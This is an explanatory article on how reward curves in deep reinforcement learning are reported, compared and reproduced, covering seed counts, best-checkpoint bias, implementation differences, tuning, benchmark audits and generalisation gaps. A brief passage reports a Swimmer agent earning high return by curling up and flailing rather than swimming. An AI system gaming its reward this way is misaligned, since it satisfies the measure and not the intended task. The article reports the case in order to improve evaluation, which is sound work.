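With three runs, an agent that averages 100 would typically have an interval from 60 to 140, too wide to distinguish it from another agent that averages 120. Tomilin and colleagues conclude that runs beyond the fifth add little on most tasks, and they use ten for their main results. But the formula gives an interval about 60% narrower with twenty runs than with five, which matters when two algorithms perform similarly.

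On two of the tasks, the interval from three runs was narrower than the one from twenty because the first three runs happened to have similar scores. For normally distributed scores, the standard deviation of three runs is less than half the true value about 22% of the time. A narrow band around a three-run curve may therefore mean only that the runs were similar by chance.

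## Where the curve is cut and which score is reported

Researchers reduce a reward curve to a single score by choosing how long to train and which point or average on the curve to report. These two choices make up the reporting window. Commonly reported scores are the last evaluation, the average of the last *k* episodes, the best checkpoint of a run and the best of several runs.

The table gives the scores of agents A and B for three cut-offs and three summaries, with A's score first. The average over training uses the trapezoid rule.

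| Training stops at | Last evaluation | Mean of last two evaluations | Average over training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 steps | 55 to 30 | 47.5 to 20 | 33.8 to 12.5 |
| 300,000 steps | 60 to 60 | 57.5 to 45 | 41.7 to 23.3 |
| 500,000 steps | 60 to 90 | 60 to 85 | 49 to 45 |

If the agents are compared on their last evaluation before the cut, A wins at 200,000 steps, the two tie at 300,000 and B wins at 500,000. Averaging the last two evaluations puts A ahead at 300,000, because B was still behind at the earlier one. If the score is the average over training, A wins at all three cut-offs. The best evaluation is the same as the last one here because neither curve ever falls, but many real curves do fall, and then the two can differ.

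### What each summary rewards

Machado and colleagues compared the usual summaries on the game *Centipede*, where two very different agents both lost ground during training. One was DQN. The other was the agent with hand-designed image features whose early high score collapsed, which used an older learning rule called Sarsa(λ). DQN's best score was much lower, but its performance was more stable. These invented returns have a similar shape:

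| Agent | Six evaluations, in order | Best | Average over training | Mean of last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable | 0, 80, 90, 85, 20, 15 | 90 | 56.5 | 17.5 |
| Steadier | 0, 20, 30, 40, 35, 35 | 40 | 28.5 | 35 |

Reporting only the best evaluation score hides the collapse completely. The DQN researchers tested their agent regularly and reported its best policy, and many later papers did the same. Averaging over training penalises an agent that has only brief spikes of success, but it still ranks the unstable agent higher here because its good period was long. Machado and colleagues found the same with the real *Centipede* curves. Only the scores from the end of training rank the steadier agent higher.

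This supports Machado and colleagues' proposal to report the score over the last 100 training episodes at 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames. The four numbers give a rough outline of the curve. Researchers who can run only 50 million frames can compare their agent at that point without repeating anyone's longer runs. Machado and colleagues also published their full curves so that others could compare agents at any other point.

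Under the proposal, an agent that collapses just after the last reporting point still gets a high score. The last 100 episodes can also cover very different shares of training. If an episode lasts five minutes, or 18,000 frames, 100 episodes take 1.8 million frames. That is 18% of the training so far at the 10-million-frame point but less than 1% at 200 million, so the early score understates the current performance of an agent that is improving quickly.

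Across 60 games, DQN's final score, at 200 million frames, was the highest of its four scores in only 35 games, compared with 50 for the Sarsa agent. Reporting the best score instead of the final one would therefore raise DQN's result in up to 25 games and the Sarsa agent's in up to 10, which favours the less stable learner. In *Asterix*, for example, DQN averaged 3,423 points at 100 million frames and 2,867 at 200 million. Some of these drops may be noise, since DQN had only five runs per game and none of its drops between 100 and 200 million frames was statistically significant.

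### Why a maximum is too high

Even if an agent's skill stays constant, its best evaluation will usually overstate it. Each evaluation covers a limited number of episodes, so its result depends partly on luck, and choosing the highest result favours lucky ones. Suppose n evaluations have the same true value μ and independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The expected maximum is

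E[max] = μ + eₙσ, where eₙ = n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

Here φ and Φ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution function. The last column below uses a true return of 500 and noise of 40.

| Evaluations | eₙ | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 500 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 523 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 547 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 562 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 600 |

With ten evaluations, the maximum is 12% higher than the agent's true performance, and with a hundred it is 20% higher. Two equally good agents will therefore get different scores if researchers evaluate one more often than the other. Playing four times as many episodes in each evaluation halves σ and therefore the bias. Averaging over more runs doesn't reduce the bias, because each run's maximum is too high by the same amount on average.

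Checkpoints also differ in skill, so choosing the one with the highest score brings some real improvement. Suppose the true values of ten checkpoints vary around 500 with a standard deviation of 30, and the noise still has a standard deviation of 40. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(30² + 40²) = 50, and the highest averages 500 + 1.54 × 50 = 577. On average, 30² / 50², or 36%, of that 77-point lead is skill, so the chosen checkpoint's true value averages about 528. The other 49 points are luck.

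The remedy is to play new episodes with the chosen checkpoint and report only their average, as Machado and colleagues recommend. In the example, that average would be 528, which reflects the checkpoint's real gain but not the luck.

The horizontal axis leaves out the environment steps used for evaluation. This hardly matters when evaluation only measures the agent, but when researchers use evaluations to choose a checkpoint, the evaluations become part of the method. Ten evaluations of ten episodes, each 1,000 steps long, take 100,000 steps, as many as Atari 100k allows for all of training.

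If a developer can test several checkpoints and deploy one, the relevant score is the best checkpoint's score in a fresh evaluation. The final score is more relevant for a robot that keeps learning while it works, because someone can restore an earlier policy only if they are monitoring the robot and have saved a copy.

### Selecting an algorithm or a run

When researchers select an algorithm by its score, they need new training runs to check it, because the original runs may have been lucky. In *RLDiscover*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write new variants of PPO, DQN and SAC. Each search screened about 230 variants, trained five finalists at full length with three seeds each, and kept the one with the highest score.

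Li and colleagues then re-evaluated the winning candidate for each of nine tasks with PPO or DQN. The new score was 0.001 to 0.071 lower than the original winning score on seven tasks and higher on the other two. Scores were normalised, and the new ones ranged from 0.12 to 0.98. One would expect this pattern from selection bias, and the paper reports the new scores. The drops were probably small because the final choice was among only five candidates with three runs each.

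A fresh evaluation removes the bias but can still be noisy. In *MountainCar*, an agent has to rock a weak car back and forth until it can climb a hill. Runs of the winning program either reached the goal, usually with a return of around −130, or failed with exactly −200. One set of three runs included two failures and averaged −178.6, while a set of ten runs also included two failures but averaged −144.9. If one run in five fails, three runs will include at least two failures about 10% of the time.

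Reporting the best run can be even more misleading than reporting the best checkpoint. Li and colleagues also produced a program that trains a simulated robot arm to pick up an object and place it elsewhere. Its three runs had returns of 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9. The best run makes the program look successful, even though the arm learned almost nothing in the median run.

Agarwal and colleagues reject the defence that the best run can be reported because a developer could train several agents and keep the best. They reply that training N agents and selecting one is a different algorithm. The best of N runs is a single result of that algorithm, so measuring the algorithm's performance requires repeating the whole procedure. If the robot-arm program succeeds in a third of its runs, the best of three succeeds 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%, of the time, but training all three takes 3 million steps instead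 of 1 million.

### The re-scoring of DER

A well-known comparison between CURL and DER on Atari 100k changed when both agents were scored in the same way. DER is the retuned Rainbow of van Hasselt's group, and CURL adds a second learning task to it, in which the network has to match two different crops of the same screen images. In *CURL*, Srinivas, Laskin and Abbeel (2020) reported that CURL had a median human-normalised score of 17.5%, compared with 16.1% for DER, and scored higher in 19 of 26 games. They described the scores as performance after 100,000 steps.

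Agarwal and colleagues found that CURL's scores were the highest of ten evaluations during training. When they scored their own runs of DER the same way, the result was far above CURL's published score. Changing the scoring rule made more difference than changing the agent, and their experiments strongly suggested that DER was the better agent.

Srinivas and colleagues used an unusually large 20 runs per game, but this could not remove the bias. The bias was probably less than the 1.54 standard deviations in the table, because an agent's early evaluations are usually worse than its later ones, so they are rarely the maximum.

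The re-scored DER also differs slightly from the original because it uses the rewards of the next 10 steps, instead of 20, before relying on its own estimate. The difference between their scores therefore doesn't exactly measure the effect of the scoring rule.

For SUNRISE, another Atari 100k agent, researchers tried eight settings with three runs each and reported each game's score at the best setting for that game. To imitate this, Agarwal and colleagues gave DER a setting that had no effect and took the best of eight groups of identical agents. This reproduced much of SUNRISE's reported improvement over DER. By the formula above, the best of eight three-run averages is too high by 1.42 / √3, or about 0.8, standard deviations of a single run.

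Baseline scores can also be maximums. Earlier papers reported different scores for SimPLe and for human players, so Srinivas and colleagues used the best reported score for each game. This helps SimPLe, one of CURL's competitors. A higher human score also lowers the normalised score of any agent that plays better than random.

### When a longer budget changes the ranking

The 60-game experiment also gives real examples of rankings that depend on the cut-off. The table lists average scores in five of the games, with the Sarsa agent's score first and DQN's second. Machado and colleagues ran these tests with sticky actions, which means the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action.

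| Game | 10 million frames | 50 million | 100 million | 200 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Asterix* | 2,088 / 1,733 | 3,411 / 3,123 | 3,768 / 3,423 | 4,395 / 2,867 |
| *Beam Rider* | 1,149 / 694 | 1,851 / 4,552 | 2,116 / 4,977 | 2,232 / 5,701 |
| *Freeway* | 28.7 / 13.8 | 31.8 / 31.7 | 31.9 / 32.4 | 31.8 / 33.0 |
| *Seaquest* | 748 / 312 | 1,204 / 1,431 | 1,327 / 1,573 | 1,403 / 1,486 |
| *Space Invaders* | 458 / 212 | 583 / 687 | 662 / 787 | 760 / 824 |

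The Sarsa agent leads in all five games at 10 million frames, but DQN leads in four of them at 200 million. The reversal is clearest in *Beam Rider* and *Freeway*. In *Seaquest* and *Space Invaders*, DQN's final lead is small compared with the variation between its runs. DQN leads in fewer than 20% of the full set of 60 games at 10 million frames, and the two agents are about equal at 100 million. DQN starts slowly partly because it has to learn useful image features that the Sarsa agent has from the beginning.

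Short training runs can still be useful for screening. Li and colleagues first trained each of their variants for 50,000 steps, then trained about 18 of them for 200,000 steps and five for a million. This took about 87 GPU-hours per search, compared with an estimated 1,330 for training every variant at full length. To check this method, they compared the rankings of 466 candidates at different training lengths using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation with the million-step scores was 0.73 at 50,000 steps and 0.80 at 200,000.

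They warn that much of the 0.73 comes from differences between tasks, so short runs may be worse at ranking candidates within one task than that figure suggests. Screening with short runs also tends to discard candidates that improve slowly at first. A screen at 100,000 steps would eliminate B, which eventually does better than A.

### A theorem about ranking reversal

Korkmaz (2026), in *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*, argues that many papers on small budgets have ignored this problem. They compare new agents with those that did best at 200 million frames, assuming that these are also the strongest baselines when data is scarce. Korkmaz supports the argument with a theorem and an experiment.

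The theorem applies to linear function approximation, in which an agent estimates the value of an action as a weighted sum of d features. It builds on an earlier result about regret, the total reward lost while learning. For the hardest problems in a certain class, and ignoring constants, logarithms and the length of an episode, the regret after K episodes is about

Regret(K) ≈ d√K + √d · I · K

I is the inherent Bellman error, which measures how far the features fall short of representing the values exactly. The first term is the regret from having to learn d weights, and the second is the regret from imperfect features. The second term grows faster, so a small, crude model can have lower regret at first and higher regret later.

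For any ε > 0, Korkmaz compares a model with d features to a smaller one with d^(1−ε/2) features and a larger inherent error. The smaller model has the advantage below d^(2+ε) episodes, and the larger one above d^(2+4ε). With d = 100 and ε = 0.5, the smaller model has about 32 features, and these limits are 100,000 and 100 million episodes. Using the error levels from the proof, the formula gives:

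| Episodes | Regret, 32 features | Regret, 100 features |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4,200 | 10,100 |
| 100,000 | 20,000 | 32,600 |
| 100 million | 10.3 million | 2.0 million |

The two are equal at roughly 580,000 episodes. (The proof does not cover very small budgets, because the lower bound on regret holds only once K is at least of the order of d².)

Korkmaz concludes that an algorithm's performance with plentiful data gives no relevant information about its performance with little data. The theorem supports only the weaker conclusion that the ranking can reverse. It compares the hardest problems in two classes and does not show how often two agents swap ranks on the same task. It does not cover neural networks, and it measures regret, which adds up losses over the whole of training, rather than final scores. The rank correlations from the screening experiment suggest that results at one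 budget give some information about results at another.

### The test on Atari 100k

Korkmaz trained DQN and six of its variants on Atari 100k and reported human-normalised scores. One variant, the dueling network, separately estimates how good a situation is and how much better or worse each action is than the alternatives. Three others, C51, QR-DQN and IQN, predict a probability distribution over returns instead of only the average. Agents of this kind were the strongest at 200 million frames when much of this research began.

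| Agent | Median | Mean | 20th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 0.048 | 0.154 | 0.003 |
| Double DQN | 0.092 | 0.317 | 0.034 |
| Dueling | 0.230 | 0.292 | 0.076 |
| C51 | 0.094 | 0.311 | 0.027 |
| QR-DQN | 0.082 | 0.217 | 0.019 |
| IQN | 0.053 | 0.205 | 0.009 |
| Prioritised replay | 0.084 | 0.279 | 0.027 |

Whether dueling is the best agent at this budget depends on the statistic. Its median and 20th percentile are each more than twice those of any other agent. By the mean it comes third, behind Double DQN and C51, but both gaps are only about one standard error, so the three agents are roughly level on that measure.

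Korkmaz attributes the weaker results of C51 and similar agents to the amount of data needed to learn a distribution. Learning a distribution over k bins with an error of at most ε takes about k/ε² samples, or 5,100 for C51's 51 bins and an error of 0.1. But this explanation may overstate how much data C51 needs, because C51 chooses actions by the distribution's average, which can be accurate even when the learned distribution is not.

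The settings are a more serious problem. All seven agents used the settings of DrQ, an agent that adds altered copies of the screen images to a dueling network, so the settings may suit dueling better than C51. Kielak's retuning of Rainbow showed that settings can easily matter this much. The experiment also used separate settings for the 200-million-frame runs, so, unlike the 60-game experiment, it doesn't compare two points on the same curves.

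The shared settings do allow a fair comparison between dueling and DrQ. The DrQ paper reported an 82% improvement over DER. Korkmaz finds that DrQ's published score is only about 11% better than that of the plain dueling agent, which doesn't use the altered images. When Agarwal and colleagues reran DrQ, it scored lower than Korkmaz's plain dueling agent.

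## Why published curves are hard to reproduce

Two papers can publish very different curves for an agent of the same name, trained on the same task and scored in the same way. Some of the difference comes from chance variation between seeds, and some from smoothing that the papers don't describe. The other causes are differences in the network, the code, the tuning, the simulator and the hardware.

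### Three levels of checking

Huang and colleagues distinguish three ways to check a result:

| Check | What stays the same | What agreement shows |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating a run | code, settings and seed | The published program really produces this curve |
| Reproducing a result | code and settings, with new runs | The result does not depend on lucky seeds |
| Replicating a result | only the description of the method | The result comes from the described method and not from a peculiarity of one program |

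Many researchers use "reproduce" to mean repeating a run exactly, running the same code with new seeds, or replicating the result with newly written code. An exact repeat gives no information about other seeds, and new runs of the same code repeat any bugs in it. Replication is the strongest check, but a failed replication is hard to interpret because the second team may have made a mistake, or the first may have left out an important detail.

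### Network size and activation

Henderson and colleagues measured how much the choice of network affects returns. They trained agents for 2 million steps, with five runs per setting, and changed one thing at a time. The table gives average final returns for three sizes of policy network. Hopper is a one-legged figure that has to hop forwards, and "64, 64" means two hidden layers of 64 units each.

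| Algorithm and task | 64, 64 | 100, 50, 25 | 400, 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, Hopper | 2,790 | 2,592 | 61 |
| PPO, half-cheetah | 2,201 | 1,314 | −1,180 |
| TRPO (original code), Hopper | 2,674 | 3,110 | 2,980 |
| DDPG (OpenAI's code), half-cheetah | 4,198 | 5,600 | 5,579 |

PPO did very badly on both tasks with the largest policy network, but DDPG did better with it and TRPO did no worse. Making PPO's value network, which estimates future returns, equally large hardly changed the Hopper score (2,704). Updates to the large policy network changed PPO's behaviour about 34 times as much as updates to the small one, as measured by KL divergence, which quantifies how much two probability distributions differ. Henderson and colleagues suggest that a large network may need a different learning rate or tighter limits on each update. The score of 61 therefore comes from one combination of settings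 and doesn't show that PPO can't use large networks.

The activation function, which each unit applies to its input, has similarly inconsistent effects. Replacing tanh with ReLU in PPO's policy network raised its half-cheetah return from 2,201 to 2,971. The same replacement in the value network lowered the return to 1,288.

Giving every method the same settings doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. With 64 units per layer, PPO and TRPO score about the same on Hopper, but with the largest network TRPO scores 2,980 and PPO scores 61. *Integrating Novelty and Surprise for Experience Prioritization and Exploration* (Yamani, Williams and MacDonald, 2026) argues that identical settings ensure that differences in performance come from the methods being tested. This is more plausible for variants of one agent than for different algorithms, but even a variant may need its own learning rate.

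### Different programs for one algorithm

Henderson and colleagues also compared several programs for the same algorithm, with the same settings:

| Algorithm and program | Hopper | Half-cheetah |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO, original code | 2,674 | 1,939 |
| TRPO, rllab | 1,303 | 834 |
| TRPO, OpenAI Baselines | 2,828 | 205 |
| DDPG, OpenAI Baselines | 1,632 | 4,198 |
| DDPG, rllabplusplus | 593 | 2,771 |
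| DDPG, rllab | 749 | 1,573 |

The OpenAI Baselines version of TRPO had the highest return of the three versions on Hopper and the lowest on the half-cheetah. When both algorithms come from Baselines, DDPG's return on the half-cheetah is 20 times TRPO's, but when the original TRPO is compared with rllab's DDPG, TRPO's return is slightly higher.

Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2017), in *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control*, found the same kind of disagreement in published scores. For TRPO on the half-cheetah, the highest average return was 2,889 after 10,000 episodes in one paper, 4,734 after 30,000 in another, and 4,855 after about 12,500 in a test of the original program. Islam and colleagues themselves reached 3,981 after about 12,500 episodes, so training length explains only part of the gap.

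Islam and colleagues could not match published DDPG results on Hopper even with the reported settings. Two earlier papers had recommended multiplying rewards by 0.1 for DDPG, but Islam and colleagues got much higher returns on the half-cheetah without scaling them. They also found that the largest network worked best for rllab's TRPO on the half-cheetah. Henderson and colleagues used the same library and task but found no benefit, with a return of 738 for the largest network and 834 for the smallest. The results differ possibly because the first paper used ReLU units and the second used tanh. The two papers reached different conclusions about network size even though they share several authors.

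Newer libraries have not removed the problem. *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (Hundal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tested five PPO implementations on 56 Atari games. Three beat the human reference in half of their runs, and the other two did so in less than 15%. Even the three stronger implementations differed significantly from one another in nine games.

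A smaller comparison of DQN programs found some likely causes in the code. Stable Baselines3 starts reducing the agent's random exploration immediately, while Dopamine waits until much later. At the start of an episode, one program also replaces missing screen images with a duplicated frame, while the other uses zeros.

Such differences can change a paper's conclusions. When Hundal and colleagues repeated an earlier study with a different implementation of DDPG, two of the three outcomes they tested flipped. They identified 23 papers that treat implementations of the same algorithm as interchangeable, 16 of them from two large conferences in 2023. This puts those papers' narrower results in doubt, though it doesn't prove the papers wrong.

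### Details that papers leave out

PPO and TRPO both limit how far one update can move the policy. TRPO sets an explicit limit on the KL divergence between the old and new policies. PPO removes the incentive to push the ratio between an action's new and old probabilities outside a set range, typically 0.8 to 1.2. Researchers widely credited this rule, called clipping, for PPO's better results.

*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) identified nine further changes in the standard PPO program that the PPO paper barely described or left out. For example, the program divides rewards by a running estimate of their spread, gradually lowers the learning rate, and gives the network's initial weights a special structure. None of these is specific to PPO, so the researchers added such changes to TRPO and removed them from PPO. They trained at least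 80 agents for each average.

| Task | TRPO | TRPO with extras | PPO without extras | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 2,791 | 3,050 | 2,735 | 3,292 |
| Hopper | 2,043 | 2,466 | 2,142 | 2,513 |
| Humanoid | 586 | 1,030 | 674 | 806 |

In the usual comparison, standard PPO beats plain TRPO, which lacks the extras, by 18% on Walker2d, 23% on Hopper and 38% on Humanoid. When both have the extras, PPO leads by 8% on Walker2d and 2% on Hopper, and TRPO leads by 28% on Humanoid.

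Engstrom and colleagues conclude that the extras matter more than the choice between PPO and TRPO. They also say that the algorithm has no significant effect once the extras are held equal, but on Humanoid the confidence intervals do not overlap in either comparison. TRPO also had an advantage, because the researchers searched for its best combination of extras but used the standard program's combination for PPO.

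ICLR Blog Track's *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2022) lists the details a programmer has to match to obtain the official results. One is a small constant in the optimiser, which the official program sets to 10⁻⁵ and the PyTorch library sets to 10⁻⁸ by default. The PPO paper doesn't mention it, and users of the official program cannot change it without editing the code. The official program also changed over time, and its scores changed with it:

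| Version of OpenAI's PPO program | *Breakout* | *Pong* | *Beam Rider* |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017, used for the paper | 274.8 | 20.7 | 1,590 |
| October 2018 | 114.3 | 13.7 | 1,299 |
| January 2020 | 409.3 | 20.6 | 2,628 |

"PPO scores 275 on *Breakout*" describes the result of one version of one program. The developers of Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL closely matched the January 2020 version of that program, and both teams report scores of about 400. Their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent replications would be, because both teams copied details from the same source.

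### Unequal tuning

Patterson and colleagues call an algorithm "fully specified" when all its settings have values. An experiment with one set of values supports a claim only about that fully specified algorithm, so a claim about PPO in general needs evidence from other settings. Patterson and colleagues recommend comparing algorithms in two stages. Researchers first try a range of settings for each algorithm, with several runs per setting, and widen the range if the best value lies at its edge. They then run each algorithm again with its chosen settings and compare only the new results.

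Like the best checkpoint, the highest-scoring setting scores well partly by luck, so a new method tried with ten settings has an unfair advantage over a baseline tried with one. The new runs in the second stage remove the part of this advantage that comes from luck. The new method may still be better tuned, so researchers also need to tune both methods equally.

Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, showed that tuned hyperparameters can transfer badly to new seeds. They tuned PPO on Acrobot, a task of swinging up a two-link arm, using random search and DEHB, an automatic tuning tool. They used three tuning seeds for each candidate setting. The scores are penalties, so lower is better.

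| Tuning method | Penalty on tuning seeds | Penalty on new seeds |
|---|---|---|
| DEHB | 76 | 381 |
| Random search | 88 | 99 |

DEHB looks better on the tuning seeds but is almost four times worse on new ones. Tuning on five seeds made its result on new seeds even worse, at 465. DEHB did better on harder tasks, so the table doesn't show that it is worse in general.

Tuning budgets can differ widely. IDAAC, an agent for Procgen, was tuned by hand using 810 training runs. DEHB, an automated tuning method, used 64 runs and found settings that ranked slightly better on average over three games. Eimer and colleagues recommend giving new methods and baselines equal tuning budgets, using separate seeds for tuning and testing, and reporting both in full. Papers rarely report which seeds they used for tuning, so readers usually can't tell whether a curve comes from the same runs that were used to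 choose its settings.

### Simulators, software versions and hardware

The MuJoCo tasks exist in several versions with nearly the same names. The ICLR Blog Track post lists published half-cheetah scores for PPO that range from 1,669 to 9,664. These scores come from three versions of the task, and the highest came after 44 million training steps, compared with 1 to 5 million for most of the others. The scores are therefore not comparable, and their range does not measure the effect of the version.

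Software versions cause similar uncertainty. *Understanding and Improving Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a failed attempt to match the results of an earlier paper on the same type of agent. There are three suspected causes: the earlier code set no random seeds, the new code did some of the geometry differently, and the PyTorch and Python versions had changed. Nobody tested these causes separately.

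Runs with the same seed can still differ if the simulator and the agent exchange messages at unpredictable times. *GzDRL* (Haridevan, Kang and Shan, 2026) compares two ways of connecting an agent to Gazebo, a popular robot simulator. The usual connection, through the messaging system ROS 2, delays actions by a varying number of simulation steps, and repeated trials gradually diverged. The paper's own method makes the simulator wait for each action, and its trajectories were effectively identical in 100 trials.

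They then trained a simulated flying robot to hover, using PPO for 500,000 steps. Five runs with the same seed had identical reward curves, final returns (18.43) and network weights at every checkpoint. With five different seeds, the final return averaged 18.08, with a standard deviation of 1.27. The five identical runs confirm that the system is repeatable, but they count as only one run when used as evidence about PPO.

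Haridevan and colleagues kept the hardware fixed, so their test does not show whether another machine would produce the same curve. Computers round as they add, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the last digit. A graphics processor may add numbers in a different order, and training can amplify the difference until the agent chooses another action.

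Hardware speed can affect reward curves more when many processes collect experience at once. Huang and colleagues describe a comparison of two programs for this kind of training, moolib and Cleanba. With identical settings, moolib's curves varied markedly between hardware configurations, while Cleanba's remained consistent.

### Checklists and shared data

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has asked authors to complete a reproducibility checklist since 2019. On the current form, authors judge whether their own paper discloses everything needed to reproduce its main results, regardless of whether they provide code and data. *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) answers "Yes", with one sentence saying that each results section documents the setup. The checklist is a useful reminder of what to report, but a "Yes" doesn't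 show that anyone has tried to reproduce the result.

Huang and colleagues' Open RL Benchmark provides the data behind the curves. By 2024 it held nearly 25,000 runs, totalling 72,000 hours of training. Each run comes with its settings, the exact versions of its software and the command that started it, including the seed. Other researchers can recalculate any summary or smooth the curves differently without training anything.

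In one example, the project's contributors changed how PPO estimates future returns and tested the change on 15 tasks. They needed only three new runs per task, because the runs of standard PPO already existed. The change made PPO worse on Atari games and had little effect on the other tasks.

The raw data behind reward curves is still uncommon. Several libraries publish only summaries or plots, and researchers often stop maintaining their code after publication. *Cleanba* had to rerun earlier programs to compare against them, because only smoothed curves were available. Bugs in shared libraries also affect the experiments that use them. *Let's Play Again* (Clary, Foley and colleagues, 2019) left one algorithm out of its Atari experiments because the OpenAI Baselines version had a bug.

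### Recent audits

*Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration* (2026), an audit of published methods, accepts a method for further tests only if its original results can be reproduced. One controller passed, with all six published measures matching to within 0.4%. That controller keeps learning while it runs, and when the auditors froze it for evaluation, its cost rose from 204 to 609 and the conclusion of a later test reversed. The auditors could make only a narrower comparison for another method, Decima, because its developers had released the simulator but not the physical test system.

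Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, audited a benchmark in which a team of agents defends a simulated computer network against a scripted attacker. They reran the two leading agents that have public code. KEEP scored −191.3, compared with a published −193.7, and H-MARL scored −131.3, compared with −129.5. (Scores are negative because the reward consists of penalties.)

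These checks used agents that others had already trained. Retraining was less successful. Rice and colleagues repaired two faults in KEEP's training program and trained three new agents at full length, which scored between −317 and −190. Only one scored within the range expected for the released agent.

Even evaluating the released agent involves chance, because the benchmark's script fixes the seed of the simulated network but not of the agent's random choices. Two identical copies of KEEP differed by up to 14.9 points over the same 100 episodes, while the top two entries on the official leaderboard are only 4.65 points apart. Clary and colleagues had found similar variation in Atari agents. On *Q\*bert*, agents trained with the A2C algorithm averaged about 2,425 points, but most scores fell in clusters above and below that average.

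Some practices have improved. Rice and colleagues could rerun both agents because the developers had released their code and trained networks, and the audit packaged all the software in fixed versions. Reporting has improved less. Rice and colleagues examined five published comparison tables for this benchmark, and none fully specified which copy of an agent it tested, how the agent chose its actions, what counted as a correct repair and which attacker it faced. A few audits cannot show how common such gaps are across the field.

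### When a repeatable score measures the wrong thing

The audit of CAGE 4 also shows why a reproducible score can mislead. The simulator deducts one point whenever a defender orders a "Restore", which resets a computer to a clean state, even if the simulator discards the order because the agent is busy. The benchmark's published reward tables don't list this deduction, which accounts for 41% of KEEP's penalties and for 40 of the 51 points by which H-MARL leads. Some deduction is reasonable, because restoring a computer disrupts work. But most of H-MARL's lead reflects how many Restores each agent orders rather than how well it limits an attacker's damage.

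Henderson and colleagues found a similar problem in Swimmer, a task in which a jointed figure should swim forwards. An agent can earn a return of about 130 by curling up and flailing. The curve rises as the agent learns to do this, and more runs would only confirm the rise. Henderson and colleagues discovered the behaviour by watching videos of the trained agents and recommend publishing such videos with the returns.

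## Whether a rising curve supports a claim of generalisation

A reward curve covers only the situations in which the agent trained, even if the curve is reproducible and its reward measures the right thing. Claims that an agent or an algorithm "generalises" go beyond those situations in at least four ways, and each needs its own plot.

| Claim | What researchers hold out | Plot that would support it |
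|---|---|---|
| The policy copes with new situations in the same task | starting states and chance events | return from new starting states, or with added randomness, against training steps |
| The policy copes with unseen levels from the same generator | levels | training return and held-out return on the same axes, for several numbers of training levels |
| The policy copes with altered tasks | versions with changed rules, colours or positions | return of one frozen policy on the original and on each altered version |
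| The algorithm works on tasks it was not tuned for | whole tasks | reward curves on new tasks, with all settings fixed beforehand |

The claim about the algorithm differs from the others because its agents may train from scratch on every new task, whereas the other claims concern a single trained policy that gets no further training.

For unseen levels, the usual measure is the generalisation gap. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, define it as

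gap = (1/N) Σ G(training level i) − (1/M) Σ G(test level j)

G is the policy's return on a level, N is the number of training levels and M the number of test levels. (In their simulated control tasks a "level" is a random seed that fixes the starting state, and M is always 100.)

Readers need both the training and test returns, because a small gap between them doesn't show that an agent does well. An untrained agent has no gap, and Cobbe and colleagues note that in some Procgen games the gap is small only because the agent does badly on training and test levels alike. An agent with returns of 90 in training and 60 on new levels has a gap of 30, while one with returns of 50 and 45 has a gap of only 5 but does worse on new levels.

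### When the training curve is already a test

Someone who infers from a rising curve that return will also be high in the target situations assumes that return rose on the training distribution and that the target situations resemble that distribution. Either assumption can be false in ways that the curve does not show.

"Resemble" can be made exact. If returns lie between 0 and 1, then for any policy π

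|V(π; target) − V(π; training)| ≤ d

where V is the policy's expected return and d is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of levels. If 95% of the target levels come from the training distribution and 5% are of some new kind, d is at most 0.05, and the return can fall by at most 0.05. But if a coin always lies at the end of the level in training and can lie anywhere in the target levels, d is close to 1, although a person would hardly notice the difference. The bound then guarantees nothing, and only a test can show what the policy will do.

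The other premise concerns expected return over the whole training distribution, whereas a training curve shows return on levels that the agent may have practised many times. Sometimes this makes no difference. Suppose the environment draws a new level for every episode, independently of all earlier ones. The policy πₖ that plays episode k has learned only from earlier levels, so its return Gₖ satisfies

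E[Gₖ | πₖ] = V(πₖ; training)

When every episode uses a new level, it tests the policy on that level before the agent learns from it. Learning theorists call this progressive validation. The training curve is therefore a held-out estimate of performance, although it includes exploration and averages over several versions of the policy. A rising curve supports a claim of generalisation if the target distribution is the same as the training distribution.

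If the levels come from a fixed set, the equation holds only the first time each level appears. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, tried both cases with CoinRun, a platform game that later became part of Procgen. The agent starts at the far left of a level, has to get past obstacles that kill it, and earns its only reward by collecting a coin at the far right. The researchers trained agents with PPO for 256 million steps on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one agent on an unlimited supply. They repeated everything five times with new training sets. These are the results for the larger of their two main networks:

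| Training levels | Solved, training levels | Solved, unseen levels | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% | 32.8 |
| 500 | 99.2% | 80.3% | 18.9 |
| 1,000 | 97.7% | 84.8% | 12.9 |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% | 1.8 |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% | 0.3 |
| unlimited | 98.1% | 98.3% | −0.2 |

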